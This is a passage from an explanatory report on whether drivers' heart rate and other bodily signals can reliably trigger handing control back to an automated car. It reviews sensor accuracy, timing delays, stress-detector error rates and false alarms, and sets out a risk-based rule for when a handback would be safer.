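| 2 | The driver moves the wheel or a pedal, and the pupils start to respond |
| 6 | The car reaches the hazard |
| 8 | Skin conductance starts to respond |
| 10 | Steering settles |
| 10 to 12 | Speed settles |
| 16 | Heart rate starts to respond |
| 22 | The skin response ends |
| 52 | The heart-rate response ends |

At 110 km/h, a car reaches a hazard 183 metres ahead in six seconds, about ten seconds before the driver's heart rate has clearly changed. The delay before that change ranged from under 3 seconds to 28 seconds.

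The true delay may be somewhat shorter than 16 seconds, because the researchers averaged heart rate over ten seconds, which blurs the start of a change. Even if averaging added ten seconds to the delay, the response would start just as the car reached the hazard. Some of these responses may also be chance, because a signal that varies at random will eventually move one standard deviation from its average. The results are preliminary, and the researchers had not yet corrected for movement and other artefacts.

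Heart rate changed very little. It averaged 72.7 beats per minute before the request, was 1.7 beats lower over the first five seconds, and was 0.5 beats higher over the first 30. The early dip is plausible, since the heart often slows briefly when something grabs attention. A trigger based on a rising heart rate would therefore measure a fall during the few seconds that matter most. Skin responses changed far more. They were 62 per cent weaker than usual in the first two seconds and 142 per cent stronger over the first 20, but the standard deviation of the second figure was 342 percentage points.

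### After the driver takes over

In their 2024 paper, Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus studied how long drivers take to settle down after taking control. They pooled 704 takeovers from two simulator experiments, in which 58 drivers played a puzzle game on a phone until the car gave them five seconds' warning to take over. They divided the period after each takeover into short windows and called a measure stable once its value no longer differed significantly from its value in any later window.

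Drivers' eyes were back on the road within about two seconds. Their pupils settled after six seconds, their steering after eight and their speed after eight to ten. Heart rate took more than ten seconds, and skin conductance hadn't settled when the analysis ended. Since the steering took longer to settle than the usual six-second warning, the researchers suggest giving drivers enough time to react and to stabilise the car.

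The heart-rate result is weaker than 704 takeovers would suggest. The last window started 12 seconds after the takeover, so a measure that "settled" at ten seconds had only one later window to match. The wristband also lost many heartbeats while people were moving. Judging by the degrees of freedom in the statistical tests, only about 100 takeovers had complete heart data with five-second windows and about 42 with two-second windows, compared with over 600 for steering.

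A longer recording with a better sensor gives clearer results. In *Effect of Cognitive Load on Drivers' State and Task Performance* (Melnicuk, Thompson and colleagues, 2021), 38 drivers wore chest straps in a simulator at the University of Warwick. They did an easy, medium or hard memory task while the car drove itself, then had a ten-second countdown before driving manually for a minute. After the driver got control, heart rate took 20 seconds to settle and RMSSD, a measure of heart rate variability, took 23. Lane keeping took up to 22 seconds to settle after the harder tasks, so in this experiment the heart measures and lane keeping settled at about the same time.

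To find the settling point, the researchers fitted straight lines to longer and longer stretches of data and chose the stretch that a line fitted best. This works for a signal that changes steadily and then levels off, but it can be misleading for one that fluctuates. On the motorway, heart rate settled sooner after harder tasks, taking 23, 18 and 16 seconds from the easiest task to the hardest. In the city, it took 23, 36 and 15 seconds. Heart rate may have settled sooner because harder tasks left it closer to its manual-driving level, but that wouldn't explain the 36 seconds in the city.

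### What the timing allows

Because of these delays, heart rate can't be used to decide who should drive during an emergency. By the time the pulse responds, the driver has already avoided the hazard or hit it, so returning control to the automation would come too late.

When a takeover is planned, such as at a motorway exit five minutes away, the car has time to measure the driver, and a delay of 20 seconds hardly matters. The measurement may still not be useful, since heart data from before the request did little to predict takeovers in the larger experiments.

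The signal might also be useful just after a takeover. Melnicuk and colleagues suggest that a car could leave lane keeping or adaptive cruise control on for longer if the driver's workload is high, and hand over the rest gradually. A slow signal is less of a problem here because the car would be continuing help it was already giving. However, a timer that kept the assistance on for 30 seconds after every takeover could have much the same effect.

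### How many heartbeats are enough?

A car has to calculate heart rate over some window of time, and a longer window makes the reading steadier but later. Suppose a driver's pulse jumps from 75 to 95 beats per minute and stays there, and the trigger acts when the average passes 90. Because 90 is three quarters of the way from 75 to 95, the new rate must fill three quarters of the window before the trigger acts. That takes 7.5 seconds with a 10-second window, 22.5 seconds with a 30-second window, and nearly four minutes with a five-minute window. Any delay before the driver's pulse rises adds to these times.

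HRV needs longer windows than heart rate because it depends on small differences between beats. If those differences were independent and followed a normal distribution, the typical error of an RMSSD estimate, as a share of its true value, would be about

1 ÷ √(2n)

where n is the number of differences. At 75 beats per minute this gives:

| Window | Differences between beats | Typical error in RMSSD |
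|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 11 | 21% |
| 30 seconds | 36 | 12% |
| 1 minute | 74 | 8% |
| 5 minutes | 374 | 4% |

Real errors are larger, because neighbouring differences share a beat interval and because breathing changes the heart rate. At 12 to 15 breaths a minute, a ten-second window holds only two or three breaths, so the result depends on where in a breath the window starts and ends.

No single minimum recording length has been validated. Researchers test short recordings by checking how well they agree with the conventional five-minute recording. For RMSSD, one or two minutes usually agrees closely, while 10 to 30 seconds can give a rough value. These comparisons mostly involve people sitting or lying still, so agreement would probably be worse for someone turning a steering wheel. They also don't test whether a short recording can detect stress.

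Melnicuk and colleagues used windows of 10 and 30 seconds, but even the shorter one was too long to provide HRV data at any point during the transfer. They left the ten-second countdown out of their HRV analysis because it was no longer than the window. They also discarded the first ten seconds of HRV data after the takeover because those readings still included heartbeats from before it.

### Electrodes, light and radar

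A heartbeat produces a voltage, a pulse of blood and a slight movement of the chest, and each can be measured.

Electrodes on the chest measure the voltage accurately enough that researchers use them to check other sensors, but few people would stick electrodes to themselves before driving to work. Carmakers such as Hyundai Mobis have therefore tried putting them in the steering wheel. *Unobtrusive Vital Sign Monitoring in Automotive Environments* traces the idea back to at least 2007, when researchers in Seoul stuck copper tape to a wheel and had three students drive 16 kilometres.

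A steering wheel ECG sensor normally measures the voltage between the driver's two hands, so it loses the signal when either hand lets go. *Towards a Continuous Biometric System Based on ECG Signals* describes how ordinary hand movements frequently break contact. While a Level 3 car was driving itself, the signal would be missing almost all the time, because the driver would have no reason to hold the wheel.

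Wrist sensors shine light into the skin and measure how much is reflected, which varies with each pulse of blood. Unlike sensors in the steering wheel, a watch stays in contact with the skin when the driver lets go of the wheel. But movement disturbs the light, as the missing data from Ljubljana suggest, and a takeover always involves movement. In *A Review of Heartbeat Detection Systems for Automotive Applications*, Arakawa (2021) calls the arrival of devices such as the Apple Watch a turning point for monitoring drivers, but describes barriers to using them in cars.

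A camera can do something similar from a distance, by detecting slight changes in the colour of the face as blood flows through it. Radar instead detects millimetre-sized movements of the chest. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PhysDrive*, compared the two on real roads in Guangzhou. They recorded 48 drivers for about half an hour each with a colour camera, a near-infrared camera and radar, then tested many ways of extracting heart rate. These were the best results for each sensor:

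| Sensor | Average error, beats per minute | Correlation with true heart rate |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | 3.65 | 0.97 |
| Colour camera | 6.29 | 0.61 |
| Near-infrared camera | 10.69 | 0.12 |

If drivers' heart rates have a standard deviation of 12 beats per minute, a device that always displayed the group average would be wrong by about 9.6 beats per minute on average. The near-infrared camera's average error was no smaller. This is a problem for carmakers hoping to reuse the cameras that already watch drivers' eyes, because those generally rely on near-infrared light to work at night.

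Even the radar figures need some caution. The researchers trained each method on 80 per cent of the drivers and tested it on 10 per cent, or only about five people, though they averaged five such tests. The figures also come from methods that estimated heart rate directly, and the error rose to more than 33 beats per minute when the researchers reconstructed the ECG waveform first and calculated heart rate from that. They blame small timing mismatches in the data, so better synchronisation may help, but for now this radar can't supply the beat-by-beat timing that HRV requires.

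Cameras have a related problem: one that takes 15 pictures a second leaves 67 milliseconds between them, which is longer than many people's RMSSD. Software can estimate what happened between frames. *A Signal Extraction Approach for Remote Heart Rate Variability Assessment* (2026) studies camera-based HRV in a driving simulator, where the light is much easier for a camera to work in than on a road.

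### Sunlight, potholes and skin

The main problem for cameras is light. If a face is too bright or too dark in the picture, the faint colour changes are lost and no software can recover them. In *Optimize-at-Capture*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by adjusting the camera continuously. Their method takes one picture with a short exposure and one with a long exposure, draws a straight line through the two brightness readings, and uses the line to choose the exposure for a third. Suppose the face has a brightness of 70 at 8 milliseconds and 182 at 22 milliseconds, on a scale up to 255. Each extra millisecond adds 8, so a target brightness of 140 needs an exposure of 16.75 milliseconds.

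The method was tested on 48 drivers on real roads. With the camera's standard automatic exposure, the average error was 14.1 beats per minute, which is worse than guessing. The method reduced the error to 7.8 and raised the share of readings within five beats of the true heart rate from 25 to 57 per cent. On one seven-minute stretch with moderate light and passing shadows, the average error was 0.8 beats, so the camera can work very well in good conditions.

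Taking three pictures in quick succession fails in rain at dusk because it limits each exposure to about 22 milliseconds, too short to collect enough light. The standard setting did better in those conditions. *PhysDrive* found a similar pattern using software trained on indoor videos, with the smallest errors around noon and the largest at night. A trigger that relied on a colour camera would therefore be least reliable in darkness and rain, when driving is often most stressful.

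Movement affects every sensor. In the Guangzhou experiment, all the methods did worse when drivers were talking. Radar doesn't depend on light, but its error grew by about 13 per cent on bumpy roads, because potholes move the chest much more than a heartbeat does. *Robust in-vehicle heartbeat detection using multimodal signal fusion* (Warnecke, Lasenby and Deserno, 2023) describes a system that combines electrodes and an optical sensor on the steering wheel with a camera behind it. These sensors have different weaknesses, so one can fill in when another fails.

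The evidence on skin tone is poor. Melanin absorbs light, so optical sensors generally get a weaker signal from darker skin. Most of the drivers in *PhysDrive* were of East Asian descent, and the researchers say this limits their conclusions about other skin tones. The 2026 experiment recruited drivers in two Chinese cities and broke down its results by age and weather but not by skin tone. In *Contactless pulse rate assessment*, Nešković, Stojmenova Pečečnik and colleagues (2025) tested 64 healthy people and supported using cameras in driving simulators, but simulators have steady light and no bumps from the road. A carmaker would need to show that its sensor works equally well on dark skin before letting it influence whether the person or the automated system drives.

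Companies are developing in-car monitoring of vital signs anyway. In June 2026 the Swedish company Smart Eye (2026) announced software that measures heart rate with the driver-monitoring cameras already in cars. In December 2026 Caradisiac's *Nous avons testé l’IA de Valeo qui lit vos signes vitaux* reported that the French parts maker Valeo was developing Make Sense, a system that reads vital signs, and that a version was already in use to detect children left in cars. Detecting a child or a collapsed driver is much easier than measuring a heart-rate rise of five beats per minute.

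### What sensor errors do to a trigger

Sensor errors cancel out much of the benefit of comparing drivers with themselves. In the earlier calculation, that comparison raised the effect size of stress from 0.42 to 1.26. A rise of five beats then stood out against a spread of only about four (5 ÷ 1.26). Random measurement errors widen the spread, and since variances add, the effect size becomes

5 ÷ √(4² + e²)

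where e is the sensor's root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes. For the best radar method in *PhysDrive*, e was 5.1 beats per minute, and the effect size falls to 0.77. For the best colour camera method, e was 8.9 and the effect size falls to 0.51. With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the trigger would catch 19 per cent of stressed drivers by radar and 13 per cent by camera, down from 35 per cent with a perfect sensor. A perfect sensor that knew nothing about the individual driver caught 11 per cent.

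This calculation slightly overstates the effect of sensor error. If a camera always reads three beats per minute too high for a particular driver, the error disappears when the car compares that driver with their own baseline. Averaging over several minutes would also remove some of the random error, but it would reintroduce the delay.

### Learning what is normal for each driver

The case for personal baselines is even stronger for HRV than for heart rate. Hakiminejad, Azimi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering through Time*, collected wristband data from 37 people over seven days before testing them in a driving simulator. They calculated RMSSD while people slept, to avoid the disturbances of the day. The average was 67 milliseconds. They then split the variance into differences between people (1,067) and variation within each person (238):

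1,067 ÷ (1,067 + 238) ≈ 0.82

Differences between people accounted for 82 per cent of the variance in RMSSD. People's usual values had a standard deviation of about 33 milliseconds, while one person's readings varied around their own average with a standard deviation of about 15 milliseconds. A single RMSSD reading therefore reflects a person's usual level more than their state at the time.

Suppose a car treats any RMSSD below 40 milliseconds as stress. If people's usual values follow a normal distribution, about a fifth of people would be below the limit even when asleep. A driver whose RMSSD is usually 100 could fall to 60, which is 2.6 of their own standard deviations below normal, without setting off the trigger. A driver whose RMSSD is usually 35 would set it off constantly. Lowering the limit wouldn't fix this, because a limit low enough to prevent false alarms for the second driver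 would miss almost every drop in the first driver's RMSSD.

Stress ratings, by contrast, varied mostly within each person. The same people gave these ratings up to four times a day, and only 39 per cent of the variance lay between people. A trigger has to detect changes within a person, but a fixed RMSSD limit would mainly pick out people with naturally low HRV.

These figures come from sleep, and RMSSD is probably less stable in someone who is awake, moving and talking. Hakiminejad and colleagues didn't test whether a person's baseline predicts how well they take over, so the experiment supports using personal baselines but doesn't show that they would improve safety.

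A car can't take its baseline from sleep, so it would need to record each driver on many ordinary journeys and measure both their average readings and how much those readings normally vary. A rise of eight beats per minute may be routine for one person and very unusual for another. The car would also need separate baselines for manual and automated driving, and would have to keep updating them as the driver got used to the car or started a new medicine. If it updated them too quickly, a driver who was stressed on every commute would gradually shift the baseline until stress counted as normal.

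The car would also have to identify the driver, because couples share cars and a hire car would have no earlier data on a new customer. A driver could log in, or the wheel might identify them by the shape of their ECG, which differs between people. The biometric system mentioned above identifies drivers this way.

Even a perfect record of someone's ordinary driving wouldn't show how their heart responds to stress. The car also needs labelled examples of the driver under stress. The driver could label them after a difficult journey, but people misjudge their own condition, and someone who has just had a fright may not want to answer questions.

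## How often would a trained detector be wrong?

Most of the alarms from a trained stress detector would probably be false. The best detectors classify nearly nine in ten laboratory recordings correctly, but stress is common in those recordings. Drivers on real roads are seldom too stressed to drive, so a modest error rate among calm drivers would produce far more false alarms than true ones.

### How to build a detector

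A simple trigger compares one measure, such as heart rate, with a threshold, while a trained detector combines dozens of measures, using software that works out from examples how much each should count. In *Machine learning-based automatic stress detection*, Calza-Metre and Borzì (2026) built several such detectors from recordings made with a wristband that senses pulse, skin conductance, skin temperature and movement.

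They cut each recording into 45-second windows, with a new window starting about every 11 seconds. They labelled each window "stress" or "baseline", usually according to what the person was doing. Then they calculated features for each window, such as several kinds of HRV and the number of skin responses, and trained a classifier to predict the labels from the features. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, each of which is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features.

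The last step is to test the classifier on people it has not seen. Neighbouring windows share three quarters of their data, and one person's windows tend to look alike anyway. If a person's windows are split between the training and test data, the classifier can score well by recognising the person. Calza-Metre and Borzì therefore trained on everyone but one person, tested on that person, and repeated this for each person. They cite reviews in which the same classifier scored over 90 per cent when the same people appeared in training and testing, and under 70 per cent when they didn't.

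### What 88 per cent accuracy means

Liu used this stricter test on the pulse and skin recordings of 30 people in a simulated self-driving car. The best of three classifiers was right 88.0 per cent of the time and had an AUC of 0.896. The other two were right more than 86 per cent of the time. Liu's baseline was automated driving without stress, which avoids the problem with resting baselines.

The three most informative features were the standard deviation of heart rate, average skin conductance and the slow-moving part of skin conductance. Average heart rate wasn't among them, so we can infer little from this result about a trigger that uses pulse alone.

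The 88 per cent score is hard to judge because Liu's abstract doesn't give the frequency of each class. If Liu's three conditions (no, low and high stress) supplied equal numbers of windows and the classifier separated any stress from none, always answering "stress" would score 67 per cent. If it separated only high stress from no stress, always answering "stress" would score 50 per cent, and the classifier's score is clearly higher than both.

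The AUC doesn't depend on the proportions of calm and stressed windows, and it suggests a slightly weaker detector. If the scores for calm and stressed windows are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUC of 0.896 puts the two averages 1.78 standard deviations apart. With a threshold that gave both kinds of window the same error rate, the detector would be right 81 per cent of the time. With false alarms in 5 per cent of calm windows, it would catch 55 per cent of stressed windows. The earlier estimate for a perfect heart-rate sensor with a personal baseline was 35 per cent, so combining signals seems to help.

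### Predicting the takeover instead

Since stressed drivers don't always take over badly, some researchers train models to predict the takeover itself.

In *Predicting Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Du, Tilbury and colleagues (2020) used a random forest to predict how well drivers would take over, based on the traffic, the warning time, and data from drivers' eyes, heart and skin before 684 takeover requests. They called a takeover good if the driver rated it above the median and bad otherwise, so random guessing would be right about half the time. The model was right 70.2 per cent of the time using data from the 36 seconds before the request, and 67.4 per cent using 18 seconds. With only average heart rate, the longest gap between heartbeats and the vertical spread of gaze, it was right 59.3 per cent of the time.

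Even the 70.2 per cent may be too high. Each driver contributed several takeovers, and the paper doesn't say whether the researchers kept each driver's takeovers together when they split the data into training and test sets. If they didn't, the model could have used a driver's typical heart rate to identify someone who always gives high ratings.

Du, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Driver Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, fixed both weaknesses. They tested the model only on drivers it had not seen, and they judged each takeover by how the person drove. A takeover counted as bad if it ended in a crash, or if reaction time, peak acceleration or another driving measure was more than two standard deviations worse than average. The model used data from the three seconds before each takeover request and was right 84.3 per cent of the time. But 719 of the 828 takeovers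 were good, so always answering "good" would have been right 86.8 per cent of the time.

That comparison is a little unfair, because always answering "good" would never catch a bad takeover. The researchers had balanced the training data to give bad takeovers more weight, which lowers accuracy. They report precision (the share of predictions that are right) of 64.5 per cent and recall (the share of cases found) of 63.9 per cent. These figures fit the accuracy only if they are averages over the good and bad classes, which implies that the model caught about 39 of the 109 bad takeovers and wrongly flagged about 60 good ones. So it missed nearly two thirds of the bad takeovers, and about six in ten of its warnings were wrong.

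The same paper reports a rare test of what bodily signals add to the model, done by removing groups of measures from it. F1 combines precision and recall into one score.

| Data available to the model | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of manoeuvre, traffic and warning time | 75.8% | 61.1% |
| Gaze, heart and skin | 77.0% | 56.3% |
| Manoeuvre, traffic, warning time and gaze | 81.8% | 61.5% |
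| Everything | 84.3% | 64.0% |

Adding heart and skin data to a model that already used the road situation and the driver's gaze raised its accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, or about 21 of the 828 takeovers. The researchers didn't separate the effects of heart and skin data, but skin data probably contributed more, because the three most important measures in the full model were all skin responses and average heart rate ranked eleventh. That average covered only three seconds, or about four heartbeats, so it may reflect a driver's usual heart rate more than their state at that moment.

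The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023) found a larger role for heart measures. In its models, they were the second most important predictors of drivers' performance, after skin measures. The models did best with data from the 11 seconds before the takeover. However, the ranking doesn't show how much worse a model would do without heart data, since other measures may carry the same information.

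The highest scores come from *DeepTake* (Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues, 2021). Its neural network predicted whether drivers would respond to a hazard (96 per cent accuracy), which of three bands their takeover time would fall into (93 per cent) and which of three levels of takeover quality they would reach (83 per cent). It used data from the ten seconds before each takeover request, and its inputs included eye movements, HRV, skin responses, the driver's current task, the car's speed and position, and questionnaires about workload and stress.

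Pakdamanian and colleagues didn't test the network without heart data, so we can't tell how much that data contributed to its success. They analysed only 17 drivers and set aside 15 per cent of the data for the final test, which amounts to two or three people if each driver's data stayed together. They measured quality by how far the car moved sideways, so a driver who moved over by one lane was placed in the top level, while one who stopped safely behind the obstacle would have been placed in the lowest.

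More recent work doesn't clearly favour heart data either. Wang and colleagues found no direct link between bodily signals and takeovers. Kim and Jo (2026), in *Towards Safer Automated Driving*, use a random forest to predict which drivers will be slow to take over, which is a different problem from detecting a bad moment in a normally quick driver. Mostafavi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From Drivers*, propose that a car should look up the most similar takeovers in its records, matching on factors such as the driver's age, trust in the car, prior activity and the traffic, and reuse the time budget from the one that went best. The researchers leave bodily measures for future work and cite findings that prediction models often fail with new drivers or in new situations.

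### What the labels record

A classifier can only learn to reproduce its labels, so its accuracy measures how often it matches those labels, which may differ from the person's actual state. In most stress experiments, the label is the condition the experimenter imposed. If someone in the high-stress condition stays calm, a detector that correctly classifies them as calm is scored as wrong.

Uendes (2026), in *Electrocardiogram-Based Mental Stress Detection Amid Everyday Activities Using Machine Learning*, used recordings of 127 people who did reaction tests, mental arithmetic and puzzles, and who learned that they would soon have to sing. Those periods were labeled as stress and the rest after each one as no stress, so someone still embarrassed about the singing while resting would be labeled as not stressed.

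Condition labels also include anything else that differs between conditions. Mental arithmetic requires effort as well as causing stress, so a detector trained on it may really be detecting effort. And if every participant does the calm drive first, the detector may learn to recognise the start of a session. (Heart rates fell in this way between the two drives of the English motorway experiment.)

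Even if every stress label were correct, the labels wouldn't show whether the person could still drive. Liu found worse lane keeping under high stress on average, but the driver was not necessarily unfit in every stressed window. A detector for a handback needs examples of both drivers who were too stressed to drive safely and drivers who were just as stressed but drove well, so that it can learn the difference.

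Liu checked the conditions by asking people how they felt, which at least confirms that they were stressed. An observer can also rate a driver's stress. In AffectiveRoad, a set of recordings of nine drivers around Tunis, an experimenter in the back seat moved a slider to show how stressed the driver seemed, and the final ratings also took the driver's own view into account. Calza-Metre and Borzì counted ratings of at least 0.75 out of 1 as stress, partly because this split the data almost evenly. But an observer who sees heavy traffic may assume that it is stressing the driver, and the detector would then learn how drivers' bodies respond to traffic.

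For *Exploring the Correlation between Physiological States and Driving Behavior on Highways*, Ji, Flormann and colleagues (2025) recorded 22 people driving on a highway for 15 minutes each, cut the recordings into 15-second segments, and labelled each segment "stress" or "relaxation" according to heart rate. Acceleration differed significantly between the two. This is evidence that drivers' heart rates are related to how hard they accelerate and corner, but it is not evidence about stress. A detector trained on these labels could reach 100 per cent accuracy by measuring heart rate, without detecting stress.

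### New people, new stressors and daily life

Researchers usually make the problem easier than it would be in a car. Calza-Metre and Borzì dropped windows in which stress and calm were too evenly mixed. They also excluded recordings of people watching funny videos from one of their four datasets. These are normal ways to get clean data, but a detector in a car would have to handle drivers who are becoming stressed or laughing with passengers.

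In one study, neural networks trained and tested on the same dataset had F1 scores of 0.69 to 0.96. The scores fell by 21 per cent on average when the networks were tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on. The datasets differed in their people, kinds of stress and labels, but all four came from the same model of wristband, so a change of sensor can't explain the drop. Retraining partly on the new dataset recovered some of the loss, but a carmaker would need labelled recordings from its own customers to do that.

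A detector's accuracy depends partly on the type of stress it was trained on. Calza-Metre and Borzì cite Prajod and colleagues, who found that detectors trained on social stress, such as giving a speech, worked better on other social stress than on mental arithmetic. In Uendes's experiment, detectors handled most new stressors reasonably well but had trouble with the singing test when they hadn't been trained on it. A frightening moment on a motorway has little in common with singing or arithmetic, so a detector trained in a laboratory may not work on the road.

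Uendes also tested how well an ECG can tell stress from movement. With 30-second windows that included rest, standing, walking and housework, the better of two models had an AUC of 0.741, well below Liu's 0.896. It correctly classified 79 per cent of windows in which people were standing as unstressed, but only 42 per cent of those in which they were walking, washing dishes or vacuuming. It mistook the rest for stress. Driving takes less effort than vacuuming, but drivers still turn the wheel and twist round to park. Lowering the sampling rate from 1,000 readings a second to 125 did little harm, so a cheaper sensor might do about as well, provided its signal was clean.

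Detectors are also less accurate in daily life. Hovsepian and colleagues, whom Calza-Metre and Borzì cite, built one that was correct about 90 per cent of the time in the laboratory and about 70 per cent over a week of normal life, judged against people's own reports.

Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025) report a much larger test, using smartwatches, in *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*. They gave students a Garmin watch that calculates a stress score from 0 to 100 using heart rate, HRV and movement. For almost three months, the students also rated their stress from 1 to 7 on their phones four times a day. In the 730 students with enough data, each extra point of felt stress was associated with a rise of only 0.49 points in the watch's score. The difference between the lowest and highest stress ratings would therefore correspond to about three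 points on the watch, while a typical student's score had a standard deviation of about 22 points.

The link between felt stress and the score also differed between students. If its strength follows a normal distribution, about a third of students would have lower scores when they felt more stressed. Time of day predicted the score far better than felt stress did.

Students mostly reported low stress, averaging 2.4 out of 7, so the watch might do better with severe stress. The watch may also be measuring something real that people don't notice. *Measuring Perceived Stress in Healthy Adults in Daily Life* describes bodily and felt stress as distinct processes that run on different timescales and often correlate only modestly. *Assessing Minority Stress and Physiological Response Through Ecological Momentary Assessment and Sensors* reports that in other studies of daily life, HRV generally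 falls as people feel more stressed, though often only slightly.

Bodily activation is a poor substitute for distress as a handback trigger. *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools* describes a study by van der Mee and colleagues in which Garmin's stress score was related to intense positive moods but not to highly aroused negative ones. A car's detector that behaved like that would respond to drivers who were enjoying themselves. A more elaborate score isn't necessarily better than a simple one. In *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (2025), heart rate alone was more strongly associated with felt stress than Garmin's score was.

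### Seven false alarms an hour

Suppose a detector works as well on the road as Liu's did in the simulator, and that its sensitivity and specificity are both 88 per cent. That figure is generous, since the AUC suggests about 81 per cent for each. Suppose also that the detector checks the driver once a minute, and that the driver is too stressed to drive safely in 1 per cent of those minutes. The 1 per cent is invented and probably too high.

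Out of 10,000 one-minute windows, 100 contain disabling stress and the detector catches 88 of them. In the other 9,900, the driver is fine, but the detector raises a false alarm in 12 per cent, or 1,188. The share of alarms that are true is

88 ÷ (88 + 1,188) ≈ 6.9%

An hour of driving would bring about seven false alarms, while a true one would come about once every two hours. The result depends heavily on the base rate:

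| Minutes with disabling stress | Alarms that are true | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 3.6 |
| 10% | 45% | 6.5 |
| 1% | 6.9% | 7.1 |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 7.2 |

The detector is the same in every row. The top row resembles a laboratory experiment, in which half the windows might contain stress. At a base rate of 1 per cent, a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99 per cent accurate, so accuracy is a poor way to compare detectors of rare states.

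Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more stressed drivers. For half of the alarms to be true at a base rate of 1 per cent, a detector that still caught 88 per cent of disabling stress would need a specificity of 99.1 per cent. A detector with Liu's AUC could reach a specificity of 99 per cent under the earlier assumption about its scores, but it would then catch only 29 per cent of stressed windows. It would give about one false alarm every 100 minutes, and 77 per cent of its alarms would still be false.

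Seven unnecessary messages an hour would be irritating, and seven unnecessary changes of control would be much worse.

### Waiting for more evidence

One remedy is to act only when several windows in a row indicate stress. If errors in different windows are independent and the stress lasts throughout, the probabilities multiply. The chance of three false alarms in a row is 0.12³, or about 0.17 per cent, and the chance of catching a stressed driver three times in a row is 0.88³, or about 68 per cent. With disabling stress present 1 per cent of the time, this gives:

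| Windows in a row | Calm drivers flagged | Stressed drivers caught | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 12% | 88% | 6.9% |
| Two | 1.4% | 77% | 35% |
| Three | 0.17% | 68% | 80% |

This rule is probably less useful than it looks, because the errors aren't independent. If coffee, a hot car or a new medicine makes a calm driver look stressed at 9:00, it will probably do the same at 9:01 and 9:02. The three one-minute windows also take three minutes, so the rule could help only with stress that lasts.

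Suppose one driver in ten has a body that the detector misreads 75 per cent of the time, while the other nine are misread 5 per cent of the time. The average false-alarm rate is still 12 per cent (0.1 × 75% + 0.9 × 5%). But the chance of three false alarms in a row is now

0.1 × 0.75³ + 0.9 × 0.05³ ≈ 4.2%

This false-alarm rate is about 24 times what independent errors would produce. If the rule still catches 68 per cent of stressed drivers, only 14 per cent of its alarms are true, instead of 80 per cent. Nearly all the false alarms go to the same people. The three-window rule would trigger about 25 times an hour for a misread driver, but only about once in 130 hours by mistake for anyone else. The system could therefore work well for most customers and be unusable for a tenth of them, which an average error rate would not show. Personal baselines would help with drivers whose hearts always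 beat fast, but not with temporary causes that last a whole journey.

A second signal can help without the delay, as long as it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the first. Skin conductance is a weak check on heart rate because excitement and mental effort can raise both. The driving is a better check. Suppose a car's lane-keeping sensors detect dangerous weaving in 60 per cent of minutes with disabling stress and in 1 per cent of other minutes (again, these numbers are invented). At a base rate of 1 per cent, an alarm based on weaving alone would be right 38 per cent of the time. If the stress detector's errors were unrelated to the weaving, an alarm that required both weaving and a stress detection would be right 82 per cent of the time.

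An alarm from the stress detector multiplies the odds of disabling stress by 0.88 ÷ 0.12, or about 7, whatever the odds were beforehand. That isn't enough to act on when the odds start at 1 to 99, but it is useful when the driver is already weaving. During automated driving, a stress alarm would need support from other evidence, such as where the driver is looking.

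## When is it safer to give the machine control because the human is alarmed?

Giving the machine control is safer only if it is likely to do less harm than the alarmed human, even after counting the risk of the switch itself. Written as a rule, a handback makes sense when

E[loss if the machine drives | signal] + cost of switching < E[loss if the human drives | signal]

Here E[… | signal] means the average harm expected, given the heart-rate reading. Stress may increase the expected harm if the human drives, but that alone doesn't justify handing control back to the machine, which might do even worse.

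*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) uses the same kind of comparison to decide whether a person or a machine should watch for faults. The method requires each one's rate of misses and false alarms, the benefits of right decisions and the harms of wrong ones, and how often faults occur. *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans* (Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues, 2020) also penalizes every change of controller, because each one adds to the human's mental load. For simplicity, the paper assumes that switching doesn't change how people drive, which is doubtful for someone who has just had control of their car taken away against their will.

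Suppose that over the next ten minutes on a dry motorway, the automation has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a crash, a calm driver 0.2 per cent and a severely stressed driver 0.5 per cent, and that switching to the automation adds 0.2 percentage points. (These numbers are invented.) Switching then carries a total risk of 0.3 per cent, so it is safer if the driver is severely stressed but not if the driver is calm. In heavy rain, the automation's risk might rise to 0.8 per cent, even without the added risk of switching, and the stressed driver's to 0.7, so the driver should keep control.

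The car can't know that the driver is severely stressed, only that its detector has raised an alarm. If 6.9 per cent of alarms are true, as in the earlier example, the average risk from a driver who sets one off on the dry motorway is

0.069 × 0.5% + 0.931 × 0.2% ≈ 0.22%

That is below 0.3 per cent, so the car should leave the driver in control. An alarm alone would justify a handback only if severe stress made a driver at least about eight times as dangerous. In naturalistic data, anger, sadness and agitation were associated with 9.8 times the usual crash risk, which would be just enough, but only if emotion caused all of the added risk.

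### After a takeover request

The rule is hardest to satisfy in a Level 3 car that has just issued a takeover request. The car usually issues one because it is about to leave the conditions it can handle or because something has failed, so it often can't take control back if the driver turns out to be very stressed.

*Human-Machine Adaptive Shared Control for Safe Automated Driving under Automation Degradation* (2021) describes systems that divide control according to the state of both the driver and the automation. Normally the automation compensates for the driver's mistakes, but when the automation deteriorates, the driver needs control immediately. If the driver is also stressed, neither the driver nor the automation is a good choice to control the car.

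Once a car has reached the limits of its normal automated driving, it can only attempt a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as slowing to a stop in its lane. This is easier than steering around roadworks, so the car may still be able to do it. But the manoeuvre could go wrong if the car can no longer detect the lane markings, and stopping may leave it in the path of traffic. A stressed driver should therefore be compared with an emergency stop. That comparison is much less favourable to the machine than one with normal automated driving.

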